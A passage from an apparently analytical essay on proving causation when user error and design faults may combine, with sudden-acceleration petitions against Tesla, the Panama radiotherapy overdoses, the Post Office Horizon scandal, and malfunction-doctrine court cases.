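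His account of the timing is weaker still. In the main part of the paper, he says a false calibration could last for minutes, but in an appendix he assumes that the car recalibrated every 0.8 seconds and that a filter smoothed the sudden jumps. He chose these assumptions to fit two real recordings in which the accelerator reading rose gradually and stayed high for about a second and a half, so the fit isn't evidence that they are right.

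The brake readings are another difficulty. In Belt's wiring list, the brake signal is a simple on-off input, and a bad calibration would not change it. If drivers were already braking, the car should have recorded it, but 90% of the crashes in the 2021 review had no brake reading. Some drivers may have had their feet off both pedals, because a Tesla slows by itself when the driver releases the accelerator. That would not explain the crashes in which drivers insisted they were pressing the brake.

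Belt proposed a direct test in which an engineer would disconnect the reference signal from the chip, supply an adjustable voltage in its place, and lower it to about 0.28 volts. If he is right, the car should behave as if the driver had floored the accelerator. He had not run the test himself because of the cost of the circuit board. A negative result would nearly rule out his theory, but a positive one would prove only that a false reference could allow a surge. As with Barr's deliberately changed bits, someone would still have to show that such dips happen in cars on the road. To find out, Belt sensibly suggested that Tesla program its cars to reject a low reference and count how often they did so.

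NHTSA opened a review of the petition, DP23-002, in June 2023 (NHTSA, *ODI Resume*, 2023) and closed it on December 4, 2026, without ordering a recall. The agency considered Belt's submissions through mid-2025, consumer complaints and information from Tesla, and found "no basis to correlate the petitioner's hypothesis with reports of sudden unintended acceleration" (Lee-Jones, *NHTSA Rejects Tesla Sudden Acceleration Recall Petition*, 2026). It considered driver error the likely cause of the incidents it reviewed (Claims Journal, *Recall of 2.2 Million Tesla Vehicles Over Acceleration Claims Rejected*, 2026). There were 23 incidents, all in cars that a person was driving without Tesla's driver-assistance software, according to a Chinese news report (快科技, *查了三年半 还是认为是驾驶员操作失误！美国驳回220万辆特斯拉召回申请*, 2026).

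The finding is about specific causation. NHTSA saw nothing to connect Belt's mechanism with the reported incidents, which is a good reason not to order a recall. The finding does not rule out that a voltage dip could raise the pedal reading, and Lee-Jones lists no bench test among the evidence.

### How much is a full-accelerator reading worth?

The value of a pedal reading as evidence depends heavily on whether a fault could have produced it. We can estimate how heavily with Bayes' rule. All the numbers here are invented.

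Suppose a recorder shows the accelerator fully pressed, and the probability of that reading after a pedal mistake is 0.95. If a fault can't corrupt the reading, the record should show a released pedal after a fault, so the probability of a fully pressed reading is only 0.01. The likelihood ratio in favor of a pedal mistake is then 0.95 ÷ 0.01 = 95. If the fault can corrupt the reading, that probability rises to 0.50, and the ratio falls to 0.95 ÷ 0.50 = 1.9.

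Suppose an investigator starts out thinking that a mistake is four times as likely as a fault. If the ratio is 95, the printout raises the odds to 380 to 1, which makes a mistake 99.7% likely and practically settles the case. If the ratio is 1.9, the same printout raises the odds to only 7.6 to 1, or about 88%, which leaves a fair amount of doubt.

Usually the investigator won't know which case applies. Suppose they think one fault in ten would corrupt the record. The probability of a full-accelerator reading after a fault is then 0.1 × 0.50 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.059, and the ratio is about 16. That is still good evidence of a pedal mistake, but much weaker than a ratio of 95. A second record would hardly change this if it took its pedal value from the same converter, because a fault that corrupted one would corrupt the other too.

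### Evidence from outside the pedal circuit

A disputed pedal reading therefore needs support from something that the same fault could not have changed. Brake lights are often the best candidate, because a passing car or a shop may have filmed them, and the brake pedal normally operates them through its own switch, separate from the accelerator sensors. But a switch can fail, and many electric cars also turn on the lights when they slow down by themselves, so lit brake lights do not always mean that the driver was braking.

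Tire marks can show that a wheel was locked or sliding, though anti-lock brakes often prevent clear skid marks. A shoe may pick up the pattern of a pedal if the driver is pressing hard when the car hits something. An electronic fault can't easily explain such a mark, but the mark may show only which pedal the driver was pressing at impact. A camera pointed at the pedals is better than any of these because it shows which pedal the driver's foot was on throughout. But someone has to install it before the crash, and its clock has to match the other evidence.

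Investigators had several of these kinds of evidence after a crash near Seoul City Hall on July 1, 2024. A 68-year-old man drove out of a hotel parking lot, went the wrong way down a one-way street and hit pedestrians and other cars, killing nine people. He said the car had accelerated by itself and the brake pedal felt hard and did not work. The car's recorder showed heavy use of the accelerator and no braking before the collisions. Video showed the brake lights off while the car was speeding up, and the National Forensic Service matched a mark on the sole of his right shoe to the accelerator pedal.

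A fault like the one Belt describes could at most explain the recorder data. It would not turn off the brake lights of a driver who was braking, or leave the pattern of the accelerator pedal on his shoe. The video covers the acceleration and the shoe mark connects his foot to the pedal, so together they are stronger evidence than either would be alone.

The Seoul Central District Court rejected his account in February 2025, convicted him of causing the deaths and injuries by negligence, and sentenced him to seven and a half years in prison. That August an appeal court reduced the sentence to five years because it treated the collisions as a single act for sentencing, not because it had any doubt about the pedal. The Supreme Court later upheld the reduced sentence.

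Video of the brake lights, shot by someone unconnected with the car, can restore most of the confidence lost because of the shared converter. In the earlier example, which uses invented numbers, the probability that the lights stay dark is 0.10 after a fault and 0.95 after a pedal mistake, a ratio of 9.5 in favor of a mistake. Even if a fault could have corrupted the recorder, so that its ratio is only 1.9, the two together raise the odds of a mistake from 4 to 1 to about 72 to 1.

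### Recording who was driving

When a car can drive itself for part of a trip, investigators also need to know whether the person or the system was in control. UN Regulation No. 157, which has applied since 2021 in countries that adopted it, covers systems that keep a car in its lane without constant driver supervision. It requires a separate data store for automated driving, which logs when the system turns on or off, when it prompts the driver to take over, when the driver overrides it, and when it begins an emergency maneuver or detects a collision.

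Each entry has a date and a time to the nearest second or so, and the car must preserve the order of entries that share a timestamp. The order can matter more than the exact time, because a swerve before the driver took over likely has a different explanation from a swerve afterward.

Such a log can settle whether the system was on, which is often the first thing the two sides dispute. It is less reliable on why control passed between the system and the driver. In the Katy crash, a log of the UN type would have recorded the driver's press of the accelerator as an override, but the car would have identified that press from the pedal signal. Belt pointed out that his proposed fault would look just like a driver pressing the accelerator to override cruise control or Autopilot. Nobody has shown that this fault has ever occurred, but an override entry in the log would not help rule it out.

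Part 563 of the US federal vehicle safety regulations specifies what a crash recorder must store if a carmaker installs one, but does not require carmakers to install one. Under the longstanding version, the required data include speed, brake status and accelerator or throttle position, recorded twice a second for the last five seconds before a crash. In December 2024, NHTSA increased this to ten readings a second for 20 seconds, but did not require carmakers to comply before September 2027.

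The longer record would show how the driver was using the pedals before the trouble started. The more frequent readings should capture most of the brief presses that NHTSA had to assume in the Corolla and the Camry, as long as the car's network refreshes the pedal value equally often. But they would not expose a fault in the converter, because the recorder would store the same false value ten times a second.

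## When does a finding of user error point to the design?

A recording that shows a driver pressing the wrong pedal doesn't explain why the driver made that mistake. If a car's controls make the mistake more likely, the driver's error and the car's design can both be causes of the crash. When NHTSA (2021) rejected Brian Sparks's petition about Teslas, it wrote that it had no evidence of a design factor that made pedal errors more likely. Costas Lakafossis, an engineer and accident investigator in Athens, thought there was one, and in March 2023 he asked the agency to recall every Tesla built since 2013.

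### The petition about one-pedal driving

In most electric cars, lifting off the accelerator slows the car, because the motor then works as a generator and recharges the battery. Drivers can do most of their driving with one pedal. Lakafossis was more concerned about a second feature. He reported that Teslas also apply the brakes by themselves at low speed, for example when the driver turns toward a row of parked cars. Lakafossis (2023), in *Motor Vehicle Defect Petition to recall all Tesla cars*, accepts that the drivers pressed the accelerator, and explains the error like this:

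1. After a few weeks with the car, the driver gets used to it slowing down by itself and stops using the brake when parking.
2. While preparing to park, the driver lifts their foot and keeps it hovering just above the accelerator.
3. The car coasts for a few seconds and then brakes by itself.
4. The driver feels the car slow and feels a pedal underfoot. In every earlier car, that combination meant that their foot was on the brake.
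5. The driver wants to stop sooner and presses harder. The motor is powerful and almost silent, so the car crashes before the driver notices the mistake.

In this account, the driver never starts to move a foot toward the brake, whereas in Richard Schmidt's account of pedal errors, the driver aims for the brake and misses. Lakafossis wanted Tesla to require drivers to press the brake pedal before the car could stop completely and go into reverse.

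Lakafossis had some evidence for the individual steps. A Greek driver whose Tesla had surged while he was parking told Lakafossis that he didn't brake with his foot because he didn't have to. Lakafossis also drove a rented Model Y and found that he could select reverse while rolling forward, without touching the brake. He pointed to the log of the 2019 crash into a pillar between two garage doors, in which the car coasted for 3.5 seconds with neither pedal pressed. But he did not measure whether drivers of these cars hit the wrong pedal more often than other drivers do. Tesla crashes are concentrated in drivers' first months with the car, which could reflect a new habit or unfamiliarity with the car.

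### Did NHTSA's reasons answer the petition?

NHTSA denied the petition in March 2026, after reviewing it and Tesla's answers to a list of questions. The agency's first reason was that Tesla is not unusual, because most makers of electric cars use one-pedal driving. That is a reason not to single out Tesla, but a common design can still cause errors. Few automatic cars had a shift lock in the mid-1980s, and drivers made fewer errors once cars had them. The agency's reason also doesn't cover automatic braking, which Lakafossis distinguished from one-pedal driving.

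NHTSA also wrote that the cars had responded appropriately to their drivers' inputs. This is good evidence against an electronic fault, but Lakafossis had not alleged one. The log should show the driver pressing the accelerator and the car responding whether or not he is right, so it is little or no evidence for or against his claim.

The agency's third reason was that it had found only "a handful of collisions" that might be relevant. That number depends on what investigators were looking for. In its questions to Tesla, NHTSA (2023) defined the alleged defect as sudden acceleration when the driver shifts between Drive and Reverse without braking. Lakafossis's mechanism would also apply to someone driving forward into a garage without shifting, as in the crash whose log he cited.

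However, the narrow definition matched the fix Lakafossis had asked for. NHTSA's last and best reason was that it had no evidence that the proposed interlock would have prevented the crashes. A lock on reverse gear would not stop a driver who is rolling forward and presses the accelerator. Lakafossis expected the lock to keep drivers in the habit of braking, which is plausible, but nobody has tested it.

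NHTSA was therefore justified in refusing the recall, but its reasons don't rule out that the controls affect pedal errors. Tesla may have the data to find out. The agency had asked which software update removed drivers' option to choose weaker regenerative braking, and when Tesla restored it. Comparing pedal errors per mile in the same cars before and after those updates would fairly test at least the effect of one-pedal driving. NHTSA mentions no such comparison in its closing summary.

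### Locks, overrides and limiters

Earlier findings of driver error did lead to design changes. The best-documented is the shift lock, which became compulsory on new automatic cars in the United States in 2010. NHTSA's *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition, DP99-004* (2000) compared reports of sudden acceleration per 100,000 cars with and without the lock:

| Model | Without lock | With lock | Reduction |
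|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ford Aerostar | 16.6 | 1.7 | 90% |
| Lincoln Town Car | 15.0 | 4.1 | 73% |
| Ford Thunderbird and Mercury Cougar | 17.3 | 2.9 | 83% |

These figures may exaggerate the benefit. If the cars without locks were mostly older, there was more time for complaints about them to accumulate, and more of them were on the road when publicity peaked. The Aerostar's lower rate is also based on only seven reports. Still, the reductions are large in all three rows, and Audi's lock had a similar effect. NHTSA noted that the lock can't prevent errors that happen when the driver hasn't just shifted out of Park.

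Brake override deals with a different problem, that of both pedals being down at once. The software then cuts engine power, as Insurance Journal (2019) explains, which helps a driver whose floor mat has trapped the accelerator or whose shoe has caught both pedals. In 2012 NHTSA proposed making brake override compulsory, and the agency's head, David Strickland, said the Toyota studies had shown it could help drivers avoid crashes (quoted in School Transportation News' *NHTSA Proposes Brake Control Standard to Curb Unintended Acceleration in Passenger Vehicles*). NHTSA dropped the proposal in 2019. A carmakers' trade group said the technology was already widespread, but without a rule there is no federal standard for how well it must work.

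Override does nothing for a driver who presses only the accelerator, as most drivers did in the Tesla crashes that NHTSA reviewed in 2021.

Pedal-error limiters are meant for those drivers. If sensors detect an object in front of or behind the car and the driver presses the accelerator hard at very low speed, the system can reduce power or apply the brakes. UN Regulation No. 175, which sets the requirements for approving these systems, came into force on June 23, 2025, according to the United Nations (2024). Japan plans to require the limiters on new automatic passenger cars from September 2028, and on imported ones a year later. Older drivers there are eight times as likely as others to press the wrong pedal, according to UN News' *Road safety gets a boost with new UN fix for ‘pedal error’*. Officials were still working on a separate global regulation in May 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, *GTR on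 Acceleration Control for Pedal Error*, 2026).

It is too early to measure the UN regulation's effect on crash rates, but Tesla's own limiter provides some evidence on the technology. NHTSA found that the limiter had activated in about 13% of the crashes with log data. The original version was designed for cars moving straight toward an obstacle, but most of the drivers were turning the wheel sharply. The 13% excludes any crashes that the limiter prevented.

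Tesla's Autopilot software director, Ashok Elluswamy, said in 2022 that the company's software prevented about 40 pedal-error crashes a day. That would be 14,600 a year, nearly as many as the 16,000 that NHTSA estimates happen each year in the United States across all makes. Either many of those drivers would have corrected themselves in time, the official estimate is much too low, or Tesla drivers make this mistake unusually often. Lakafossis suspected the last, but Elluswamy gave no data to check it against.

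### How 28 patients in Panama received too much radiation

A case from medicine shows more clearly how a user's error and a design fault can combine, because investigators could reproduce what happened and the hospital had kept records. Between August 2000 and March 2001, the Instituto Oncológico Nacional, a cancer hospital in Panama, gave 28 patients far more radiation than their doctors had prescribed. Panama's government asked the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for help, and the IAEA's *Investigation of an Accidental Exposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Panama* (2001) describes what a team of doctors and physicists found.

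Radiotherapy staff put blocks in the path of the beam to shield healthy tissue. At this hospital, a physicist traced the outline of each block on an electronic tablet, and planning software from the American company Multidata calculated how long the beam should stay on. The software accepted at most four blocks for each beam direction. When an oncologist wanted five, the physicists at first left the smallest one out of the calculation, which made the dose a few percent too low. In August 2000 they got around the limit by tracing all the blocks as if they were one, with one loop around the inner edges and another around the outer edges. This was also quicker, so they used it for some treatments with only four blocks.

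If both loops went in the same direction, the software underestimated how much radiation would reach the tumor and calculated a treatment time about twice the correct one. If they went in opposite directions, the time was essentially correct. The software gave no warning, and its diagram of the blocks looked right in both cases. The manual did not explain how to trace the blocks, but it stated that clockwise and counterclockwise outlines gave the same result. A physicist could easily take that to mean that direction never mattered.

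Two physicists checked that they had copied the numbers correctly into each patient's chart, but nobody recalculated the treatment time by hand. In November, oncologists noticed that some patients had unusually prolonged diarrhea. The physicists reviewed the charts and found nothing wrong, because they assumed the computer was right. Outside auditors tested the software in February 2001 and measured doses within about 2% of the prescription. Nobody had told them about the new way of tracing, so their tests left out the one condition that triggered the error. The physicists discovered the error in March. By the time of the IAEA's visit, which began in late May, eight of the patients had died, at least five of them probably from the radiation.

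The IAEA team then ran the software with the same four blocks, changing only how they traced them. The error appeared only when both loops went the same way. Even one small block in a corner produced it. That established general causation. For specific causation, the team had the patients' charts, which recorded how long each treatment had lasted. No comparable record existed for Jean Bookout's Camry. The 28 patients' treatments had lasted about twice as long as those of a sample of other patients with the same kinds of cancer.

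| Condition | Who controlled it | What would have prevented the overdoses |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing the blocks as two loops in the same direction | The hospital's physicists | Tracing each block separately |
| Accepting that outline and miscalculating the time | Multidata | An error message or a correct calculation |
| No independent check of the calculated time | The hospital | A hand calculation before the first treatment |

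All three conditions pass the but-for test. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, listed all three as contributing factors. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, said in its summary that the IAEA had concluded the cause was the way staff had entered the data. That is true, but someone who read only that summary could think the software had worked properly.

The hospital's mistakes don't excuse software that displayed a correct-looking diagram next to a treatment time twice as long as it should have been. Multidata did have a reasonable defense, because it had told users in its manual to verify results "through independent means" and the physicists never asked the company whether their shortcut was safe. In 2003 the FDA obtained a court-approved agreement that stopped Multidata from manufacturing its devices. According to the trade magazine MD+DI, the agency cited the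 overdoses in Panama and years of manufacturing problems.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a human operator can absorb the blame for a failure much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. The crumple zone protects the people in the car, while blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology and its maker, even when the operator had little control. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the plane. Accounts of the crash emphasized the pilots' mistakes, but Elish points out that automation had left them with little practice for the situation they suddenly faced.

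Some operators do have control and misuse it. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to watch the road and brake if necessary, but she had been looking at her phone. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. Vasquez was not merely a scapegoat, because she had working brakes and a clear duty to use them.

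Elish's concept still helps explain why the blame was so uneven. People are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works, and Uber had given one person that job for hours at a time. The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak supervision and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. A person in the driver's seat may have only partial control, so an investigator has to establish what that person could see and do in the time available.

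### Two substitution tests

Two questions can help an investigator decide whether a user's error also points to the design:

- **Another user:** would another competent person have made this error in the same situation?
- **Another design:** would this person have made the error, or done the same harm, with a reasonable alternative design?

A literal answer to whether another user would have made the same error can be misleading. Even without a shift lock, Aerostars had only 16.6 reports of sudden acceleration per 100,000 vehicles, so almost any other driver in the same seat would have driven off safely. It is better to ask how often competent people make the error with this design, and whether they make it less often with another.

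The Aerostar figures also give a rough answer to the question about another design. If the lock reduces the rate from 16.6 to 1.7, then the share of incidents in cars without it that it would have prevented is:

(16.6 − 1.7) ÷ 16.6 ≈ 90%

A lock would probably have prevented an Aerostar from suddenly accelerating as its driver shifted out of Park, even if pressing the wrong pedal was entirely the driver's fault. This assumes that the two groups of cars were otherwise similar and that their owners were equally likely to complain.

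In Panama, the answers differ for the two mistakes at the hospital. Another competent physicist could easily have traced the loops in the wrong direction, since the same staff traced them in both directions at different times without knowing that the direction mattered. Skipping the hand calculation is harder to excuse, because checking a new procedure is a basic part of the job. An error message would have prevented the harm from both mistakes.

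The alternative design also has to be reasonable. After an accident, it is easy to think of a safeguard that would have prevented it and overlook the trouble it would cause at other times. An overly sensitive pedal-error limiter might hold back a driver who urgently needs to get off a railroad crossing with a barrier in front of the car. A company deciding which actions an AI agent may take without confirmation faces a similar trade-off, because users who see constant warnings may stop reading them.

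Nobody has published the error rates needed to judge whether another driver would have made the same mistake in the Tesla crashes. It is doubtful that the interlock Lakafossis proposed would have prevented them. A limiter that also works while the driver is turning is more promising, because it could act after the driver has pressed the wrong pedal, whatever led to the mistake.

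## Who must prove the cause when the maker holds the evidence?

In Panama, investigators could run the planning software themselves and compare its results with the hospital's charts. People in a dispute with a maker can rarely do the same, because the maker usually holds the code, the error records and the history of earlier complaints. The outcome can therefore depend on which side has to prove its account.

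### How a shortfall became the branch manager's debt

In 2000, the British Post Office introduced an accounting system called Horizon, which Fujitsu ran for most of its life. Subpostmasters, who managed branches under contract, had to use it. According to *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (Fraser, 2019), a High Court ruling on the system's reliability, Horizon calculated every four or five weeks how much cash and stock a branch should have, based on the previous balance and every transaction since. The subpostmaster then counted what was there. If the count was lower than Horizon's figure, the Post Office held the subpostmaster responsible for the shortfall.

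A shortfall could mean that the manager had miscounted, that someone had stolen the money, or that Horizon had calculated the wrong figure. The Post Office blamed the managers' carelessness, fault or crime. Many managers made up the difference from their own savings. By 2015, more than 900 people had been prosecuted, about 700 of them by the Post Office itself. The managers could recount the cash, but they had no comparable way to check Horizon's figures.

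### Presuming that the computer worked

A rule of evidence in England and Wales made their position worse. A 1984 law required anyone relying on computer evidence in a criminal trial to prove that the computer was working properly. Computer Weekly reports that a presumption replaced this requirement on the advice of the Law Commission, a law reform body. Courts now assume that a computer worked correctly unless there is evidence that it didn't.

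According to the Expert Witness Institute's *Call for evidence use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, a defendant need only show that the software may not have been working correctly to rebut the presumption. The side relying on the evidence must then prove that it was. Even a possible fault in Horizon was hard for branch managers to show, because the best evidence was in Fujitsu's error records, which they couldn't see.

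The presumption is reasonable for most computer evidence. Few people dispute the time on a text message, and prosecutors would waste a lot of effort if they had to prove that every phone worked. The presumption is much less reasonable when the computer's arithmetic is the main evidence that a crime took place. Probable Futures, an academic project on AI in policing, told the government that the presumption had led to miscarriages of justice. It was probably not the only cause, because some defendants could have met the low bar for rebutting it if the Post Office had given them the records of known bugs.

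In January 2025, the UK government asked for views on the presumption that computer evidence is correct (*Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025)). It was considering a change that would apply to evidence that software generates, such as an account balance, but not to evidence that a device merely records. National Technology News' *UK government to examine the presumption that computer evidence is always correct* reported the government's concern that proving every device worked could delay trials. Responses were due by April 15, 2025. In 2026, the government's page still listed the call for evidence as closed, with no outcome, and the presumption still applied.

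### Tracing bugs or counting branches

A group of 555 subpostmasters sued the Post Office, and in 2019 Fraser held a trial about the software alone. Each side had one computing expert.

Fujitsu staff opened a ticket for each incident and summarized many of the problems in a log of known errors. Jason Coyne, the managers' expert, and a few assistants searched these records for bugs that had changed branch accounts. Coyne and Robert Worden, the Post Office's expert, agreed that there was strong evidence that between 12 and 29 separate bugs had caused lasting discrepancies. In court, Coyne struggled with the upper figure, saying 13, then 21, and finally 22. The judge, Fraser, accepted that Coyne had misread a table under pressure. The exact number matters little for general causation, because even 12 bugs are enough to show that Horizon could create a false shortfall.

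One of the bugs, named after the Scottish village of Dalmellington, shows how easily a software fault can pass for a user's mistake. It affected managers who brought cash to small outreach branches. After they recorded a delivery, the screen failed to close, and each further press of Enter recorded it again. One branch's accounts were wrong by about £25,000. The Post Office's lawyer suggested in court that this was human error. Coyne replied that the defect "made it look like a human error", and Fraser agreed. Fujitsu took five years to discover the bug. The Post Office corrected nearly all the affected accounts, but until then the managers had a debt on their books that they could not explain.

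Coyne also cited the more than 10,000 transactions a week that Fujitsu staff had to handle by hand because two sets of records disagreed. Fraser took this as a sign that something was going wrong. This is weaker evidence than the individual bugs, because Horizon handled about 6 million transactions a day, so only roughly one in 3,600 was affected. A mismatch with a bank's records is also not necessarily an error in a branch's accounts.

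Worden, who had a doctorate in theoretical physics, argued from averages:

1. The Post Office had about 13,560 branches over 19 years, which makes roughly 3 million monthly accounts.
2. The claimants' branches handled only 37% as many transactions as the average branch. He adjusted for this by replacing the 3 million with 8 million.
3. He imagined a bug that had struck 16 times, costing £1,000 on average. The chance that it struck a particular claimant's branch in a particular month was 16 in 8 million, or 2 in a million.
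4. For even a one-in-ten chance that such a bug struck that branch in that month, Horizon would need 50,000 of them.

Nobody had found anything like 50,000 bugs, so Worden concluded that a manager who blamed a bug for a £1,000 shortfall was almost certainly wrong. He estimated that bugs could explain at most 0.4% of the money the claimants said they had lost.

Fraser called this method "wholly flawed". The two sides had agreed to ask whether bugs could cause shortfalls, but Worden had calculated how much they were likely to have cost. He had also treated the claimants as a random sample of all branches, though they had sued because they had unexplained shortfalls. Nobody knew how many bugs Horizon had, how often each had occurred or how much each had cost, so the calculation lacked its most important inputs.

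Averages are also misleading because many bugs affected only certain branches. The Post Office's lawyer compared a bug to lightning, which strikes a few people at random. Coyne pointed out that lightning would very rarely strike one person five times. The Dalmellington bug had hit one branch five times, because only branches with an outreach service could trigger it.

Worden's last step contains another mistake. He calculated how rarely a bug strikes in an ordinary month, but the managers were asking about months in which money was already missing. For those months, he needed to compare bugs with the other possible causes, which may also be rare. Suppose that Horizon had 20 bugs as common as the one in his example. Together they would cause a £1,000 shortfall in 40 of every million branch-months. On Worden's reasoning, a manager who blamed a bug would have a 0.004% chance of being right.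 Now suppose that mistakes and theft cause unexplained shortfalls of this size in 160 of every million branch-months (an invented number). Bugs then cause 40 of the 200 shortfalls, so the manager has a 20% chance of being right. A 20% chance is too low to prove a bug, but far too high to ignore, and certainly too high for a criminal conviction.

### Who could see the records?

A month into the trial, Worden thought of a better method, which was to search Fujitsu's documents for the claimants' branch codes and so look for evidence about the accounts in dispute. This gave an estimate of 0.6%, but the Post Office never asked to use it as evidence. The search could only have found bugs that somebody had noticed and recorded, so it would have missed the Dalmellington bug during the bug's first five years.

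Some of the documents were of a kind that Coyne had requested in July 2018, when the Post Office's lawyers told him they were irrelevant. In October 2019, after the hearings had ended, the Post Office disclosed another 5,000 entries from the log of known errors. Even the full log would have been incomplete, because Fujitsu did not always log the errors it knew about.

The Post Office had long insisted that nobody outside a branch could change that branch's accounts. Fraser found that Fujitsu staff could insert, edit or delete a branch's transaction data without the manager's knowledge or consent. In a ticket from 2011, Fujitsu noted that support staff had permanent permission to change the live database, although they were meant to get it only temporarily for emergencies. This greatly weakens Horizon's records as evidence against a manager, because the manager might have entered a transaction,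 a bug might have duplicated it or a Fujitsu engineer might have added it.

Worden had also argued that if bugs were making money vanish from branch accounts, the money would have to turn up somewhere else. Some of it may have turned up in a suspense account, where the Post Office kept sums that it could not match to a branch or a client. After three years, the Post Office could count those sums as profit. Worden told the court that he had read a report containing this point but had not noticed it.

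Fraser ruled for the subpostmasters on the main issues, as their barristers explain in *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* (Green, Donnelly and colleagues, 2020). Both experts had agreed that Horizon was "relatively robust" by 2019, but Fraser noted that this was partly because people kept finding and fixing bugs, so it must have been worse before. He ruled on general causation, finding that Horizon could create false shortfalls, and left the cause of each subpostmaster's shortfall for later. Most of those questions never came to trial, because the Post Office settled the case that December. In 2024 Parliament passed a law quashing hundreds of convictions, without anyone re-examining each branch's accounts. That was fair to people who should not have been convicted on such evidence, but it doesn't establish what happened to the money in every case.

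### The missing file in Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance software on. He dropped his phone and reached for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

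Both sides accepted that McGee had been pressing the accelerator, which overrides Autopilot's speed control. They disagreed about whether Tesla had made a crash like this more likely by letting drivers use Autopilot on unsuitable roads and doing too little to keep them attentive. To argue that it had, the plaintiffs needed to know what the car had detected and whether it had warned McGee. A few minutes after the crash, the car sent Tesla a file with this information and deleted its own copy. Tesla said for years that it couldn't find the data. In 2024 the plaintiffs hired a hacker known online as greentheonly, who recovered it from the car's computer. Tesla then found the file on its own servers. The company denied hiding it deliberately.

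Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains that Tesla usually defended Autopilot cases by blaming the driver. That defense worked in the first trial over a fatal crash, in which the driver had been drinking. In Benavides, the victims were bystanders, and the judge decided that a jury could reasonably find Autopilot's design defective.

In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It valued the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports that $19.5 million of Tesla's share was for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, and that the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

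The jury set the percentages by comparing how far each party's conduct had fallen short, in order to divide the damages. They don't mean that one party caused a third of the crash and the other two-thirds, because McGee's inattention and the car's design may both have been but-for causes.

Tesla asked the judge, Beth Bloom, to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla said it would appeal. Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026) reports that Tesla also cites a pretrial agreement that it says limits punitive damages to three times the compensation. If the limit were based only on Tesla's share of the compensation, the total would fall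 to about $170 million.

### When nobody can name the defect

Sometimes the machine never stored the data, so no examiner can recover it. American courts have had to decide whether a driver can still win without identifying the fault.

The best-known answer comes from a case about a Ford Aerostar minivan. In 1991 Kathleen Jarvis started her six-day-old van in her driveway in Woodstock, New York. She said her foot was resting lightly on the brake. The engine raced and the van took off. She pumped the brake with both feet, but the van traveled about 330 feet and overturned in a ditch. She suffered a head injury and could not return to her job.

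In *Jarvis v. Ford Motor Company* (Sotomayor, 2002), Samuel Sero, an electrical engineer, testified for Jarvis that two simultaneous electrical faults could make the cruise control open the throttle, and that the faults might leave no trace. Ford's expert agreed that a particular pair of short circuits would have this effect, but denied that it would happen in practice. He also said that a valve would have closed the throttle as soon as Jarvis braked. Ford argued that Jarvis had pressed the accelerator by mistake while the parking brake was on.

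The jury found Ford negligent and assigned 65% of the responsibility to Ford and 35% to Jarvis. The trial judge threw out the verdict because Jarvis had not shown that the faults Sero described were likely to have occurred. In 2002 an appeals court reinstated it. Sonia Sotomayor, who later joined the Supreme Court, wrote that New York law does not require a plaintiff to prove a specific defect. Jurors may infer one if they find that the product did not perform as its maker intended and that nothing else explains the accident. They could believe Jarvis's testimony that she was braking, which would mean the van had malfunctioned.

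When Jarvis sat in the van again, both her feet fitted side by side on the brake pedal, but on the accelerator she had to put one on top of the other. That supports her account if she correctly remembered using both feet. A passerby saw no brake lights, which counts against Jarvis's account, but the passerby was jumping out of the way at the time. The jury also heard that Ford had reports of sudden acceleration in 560 Aerostars, but such reports don't show which pedal the drivers had pressed.

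A federal judge applied similar reasoning to Toyota's software in October 2013, a few weeks before the Bookout verdict. Ida St. John had stopped her 2005 Camry at a stop sign outside a school in Georgia. She said that when she lifted her foot from the brake, the car "just went wild". It crossed the school grounds and hit a brick column. She died three years later, and her estate continued the lawsuit.

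In Selna (2013), in *In re Toyota Motor Corp. Unintended Acceleration Marketing, Sales Practices*, the judge, James Selna, was strict about what the experts could say:

- They could not mention a bug that supposedly opened the throttle fully, because they could have tested it and hadn't.
- Michael Barr could not tell the jury about the death of Task X, the program task that calculated the throttle angle. By his own account, this freezes the throttle where it is, and St. John's car had been standing still with its engine idling.
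- Neither Barr nor another software expert could say that bugs had caused the crash. They had found many things that could have caused it, but Selna thought the gap between possible and actual causes was too wide.
- No engineer could testify as a fact that she had been braking. That was for the jury to decide.

Selna excluded all this but still allowed the design-defect claim to go to trial. The Camry's software kept no record of its own failures. An empty record would have helped Toyota, but without any record, the lack of a known failure was "merely inconclusive". He would not make the estate "trace the untraceable". If jurors believed that St. John had not pressed the accelerator, they could conclude that the car had malfunctioned. Selna suggested that they should have to answer separately whether St. John had pressed it. This is a good idea, because a general verdict, or a split like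 65 to 35, doesn't show what the jury believed on that point.

### The weak step in the inference

Lawyers call this kind of reasoning the malfunction doctrine. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law, allows the inference if the accident is of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect, and if causes other than a defect at the time of sale don't fully explain it. Its examples include a new car whose steering wheel suddenly spins after the driver feels something crack. For sudden acceleration, the argument has four steps:

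1. The driver did not press the accelerator.
2. The car accelerated strongly anyway, so it malfunctioned.
3. Nothing that happened after the sale, such as a bad repair, explains the malfunction.
4. Therefore the car was defective when the maker sold it.

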